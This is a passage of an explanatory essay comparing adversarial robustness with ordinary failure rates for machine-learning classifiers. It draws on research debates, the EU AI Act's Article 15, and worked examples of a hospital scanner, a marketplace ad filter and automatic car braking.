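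The remaining reason is to compare classifiers with people. Classifiers match human accuracy on many ordinary tests, yet an attacker can often reduce them to random guessing with changes that hardly affect a person. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat adversarial robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. *Safetywashing* (2024) checked whether scores on adversarial robustness benchmarks simply follow models' general capabilities. Some of the benchmarks did seem to measure something distinct, but others could be criticized for mostly rewarding more capable models. The comparison with people is a reason to do research, but it doesn't help much in judging a system in use. For example, a marketplace needs its filter to catch banned adverts, whether or not the filter makes the same mistakes as a person.

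Gilmer and other critics think the field has concentrated on the wrong worst case. In their view, robustness to small ℓp perturbations has little to do with security or with reliability in ordinary use, and training for it can make a model perform worse in fog. They want harder and more varied tests. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) makes the milder complaint that it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to vision systems in real use.

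Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp limits don't match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails even against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is convincing for a website where the attacker uploads a file and controls every pixel. It is less convincing for a camera at a locked gate, because an attacker can change a face or a number plate but can't set the exact pixel values that the camera records. Both sides accept that a good ℓp score doesn't make a system secure, but they disagree about how much a bad score matters.

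### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that criminals use the methods in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand.

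The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades. So even though criminals try to evade the detector every day, most of the difficult cases came from changes that Apruzzese and colleagues call "natural" and that its developers could not have predicted.

As the researchers acknowledge, this evidence can't show that attackers never compute gradients. The sample consists of pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it could miss the work of a skilled attacker, who would aim for a page that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence. Similarly, an incident database contains only what someone has noticed and reported.

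Newer work hasn't changed this conclusion much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, still relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there are no known gradient attacks. It adds no count of incidents, but argues that the most practical attacks in this area are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues write in the NIST taxonomy that attacks on machine learning have been growing in sophistication and impact, but their examples of attacks on image classifiers, such as stop signs read as speed limits, are best known from researchers' demonstrations.

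An attacker who doesn't use gradients can still adapt. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most successful, and repeats. This is still a search for the model's worst case, but with less information. People can also search using their experience. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

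The winners were also the last of the leading teams to submit their solution, and the third-placed team submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, is misleading because it leaves out people's time. They want threat models to include that time and to describe the whole system around the model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has four layers. The early ones block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. A spammer has to get past every layer and may receive no useful feedback from any of them.

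They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues disagree, saying that a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is of very little use. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, like a password.

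The right view depends on the defender. A company that updates its filter every week benefits from a trick that takes spammers a month to work out. A manufacturer that builds the same trick into a device and sells it for ten years can't expect it to stay secret. A published defence isn't secret, so Carlini's standard is right for research papers.

### Two paragraphs of European law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for accidents and attacks, both in the European Commission's *Article 15*. They apply to high-risk AI systems, which include those in medical devices and those that decide university admissions. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to withstand outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how the system is used, what it outputs or how well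 it works. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches these paragraphs to the two branches of machine learning research. Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers a case where a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and its images look different, while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers a case where someone perturbs an X-ray image to change the diagnosis.

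They object that EU law already defined cybersecurity more broadly. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a cyberthreat is any circumstance, event or action that could harm computer systems or their users, whether or not anyone intended it. They write that the AI Act "artificially splits" this concept by assigning accidental causes to robustness and only deliberate ones to cybersecurity.

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. But the certificate is based on the broad definition and the requirements on the narrow one, so providers can't be sure which meaning applies. This inconsistency between the two laws doesn't show that the distinction itself is mistaken, and Nolte and colleagues use the same distinction to explain the research.

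They also notice that the wording is stricter for accidents, where a system must be "as resilient as possible", than for attacks, where it must only be "resilient". They suggest that providers have more control over accidental causes than over what attackers do. Both duties allow some remaining risk, since no complex model resists every attack.

Neither paragraph specifies whether a provider should measure a failure rate or a worst case. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act contains no metrics or pass marks for robustness. They want standards for particular uses that specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. For example, they consider protection against attacks crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily relevant for an epidemiologist forecasting a virus's spread. Carlini and colleagues question who would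 profit from attacking a car, so even the car example is open to argument.

The European Union delayed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By that month, only one of the standards had appeared, on quality management.

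### What an auditor would need to know

The NIST taxonomy has no counterpart to paragraph 4, because it covers only attacks. It measures risk by how much a possible event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, since this depends on the application. A developer who follows the taxonomy still has to choose a threshold, as with Zhao's approach.

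*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of change in one framework. An auditor starts from a specific claim that names the system, the behaviour that must stay acceptable, the conditions and the pass mark. For example, a provider might claim that a classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy under Gaussian noise of a stated severity. Evidence for this claim doesn't support a claim about attacks or fog. The evidence can also go out of date if the model or the data change after launch.

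Researchers derived 43 requirements for audits of this kind from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, about parts of a system that come from outside suppliers. This shows that people in the field find the list sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether it makes real audits better.

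### Three systems, four questions

A provider can often choose between the two standards by asking who gains from an error, whether they can choose the input, whether they can try again, and how much harm one error does. The answers differ greatly between a classifier that detects tumours in hospital scans, a marketplace filter that blocks adverts for live alligators, and automatic braking in ten million cars.

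| | Hospital scanner after an equipment change | Upload filter | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from an error? | Almost nobody | The seller | Almost nobody |
| Can they choose the input? | No, the new machine alters every scan | Yes, within what still works as an advert | No |
| Can they try again? | Nobody is looking for an error | Yes, with new photographs or accounts | Nobody is trying, but the cars make a billion decisions a day |
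| What does one error cost? | A missed tumour or a needless examination | An illegal sale and a trick that others can copy | Possibly a crash |

The hospital needs a failure rate, measured on scans from the new machine. Suppose it takes 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show a tumour, and the classifier missed 5% of tumours on the old machine but misses 12% on the new one. The classifier would then miss seven more tumours a year, an increase that a certificate of robustness to small perturbations would not have revealed.

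Measuring the new rate is slow, because the hospital needs a year to collect 100 scans with tumours. Even then, 12 misses out of 100 would be consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 20%. The hospital would do better to pool labelled scans with other hospitals that use the same machine, and to have doctors check every scan in the meantime. It should also report the rate separately for different groups. Tamponi and colleagues mention patient size and radiation dose as sources of variation, and the average miss rate can be low even when the rate among large patients is high.

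Someone who broke into the hospital's network could perturb a scan, but could probably change the written diagnosis with less effort. The hospital needs to assess that threat separately. *Complete Guide to FDA Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* quotes guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that safety and security risk management are "distinct but connected processes". According to the same guidance, no one can estimate the likelihood of a security incident from past data, so the hospital can't simply add attacks to its failure rate. The FDA last revised its guidance in February 2026 (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026).

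For the marketplace, a failure rate from ordinary use is a poor guide to how often the filter will miss adverts from people trying to beat it. Suppose sellers who have never heard of the ban post 1,000 alligator adverts a month, and the filter misses 1% of them, so ten get through. Then one seller finds a photograph that the filter accepts, others copy it, and 300 more adverts get through. The total is now 310, although the filter hasn't changed and the 1% was correct for the original sellers.

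The literal worst case isn't much use here either. A seller can submit any photograph that still advertises the animal, and every realistic filter gets some of those photographs wrong, so every filter's worst-case accuracy is zero. The marketplace can instead measure how much work it takes to get an advert through. It could pay testers to beat the whole system, including the limits on new accounts and the human reviewers, and record how many hours they need and how long each advert stays up. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that real attackers don't launch attacks that are too expensive. If getting one advert through takes 40 hours of work and the advert disappears within a day, most sellers will give up.

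The same filter should be judged by its failure rate for its other type of error, which is blocking harmless adverts. People who sell toy alligators choose their own photographs and aren't trying to get their adverts blocked. If honest sellers post a million adverts a month and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, that is 1,000 adverts a month. How many of these errors the marketplace should accept depends on what it sells. For a filter that keeps harmful videos away from children, Tamponi and colleagues think it is better to block some harmless videos than to show a harmful one.

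### A billion decisions a day

Rare errors can matter even if nobody attacks the cars. If each of the ten million cars decides 100 times a day whether there is an obstacle ahead, together they make a billion decisions a day. If one decision in a billion is dangerously wrong, and errors are independent, the fleet will average one dangerous error a day. The chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% within a week. The same error rate would be harmless in a phone app that labels holiday photographs.

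A failure rate is still the right standard for the cars, but the acceptable rate is too low to confirm by random testing. To expect no more than one dangerous error a year, the manufacturer needs a rate below about 3 in a trillion. Showing this would take about 1.1 trillion random tests without a failure.

Carlini and colleagues' argument about rare failures is most useful in a case like this. A deliberate search can find errors that random tests would almost certainly miss, and the manufacturer can correct them before selling the cars. But the search should be limited to things that cars encounter, such as low sun, wet roads and unusual vehicles. A car will eventually meet a white lorry against a bright sky, but chance will practically never produce a computed pattern of pixel changes.

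The manufacturer also can't assume that errors are spread evenly over the year. A misleading billboard beside a busy road could cause the same error in every car that passes, so an average of one error a day could mean that all 365 of the year's errors happen on one morning.
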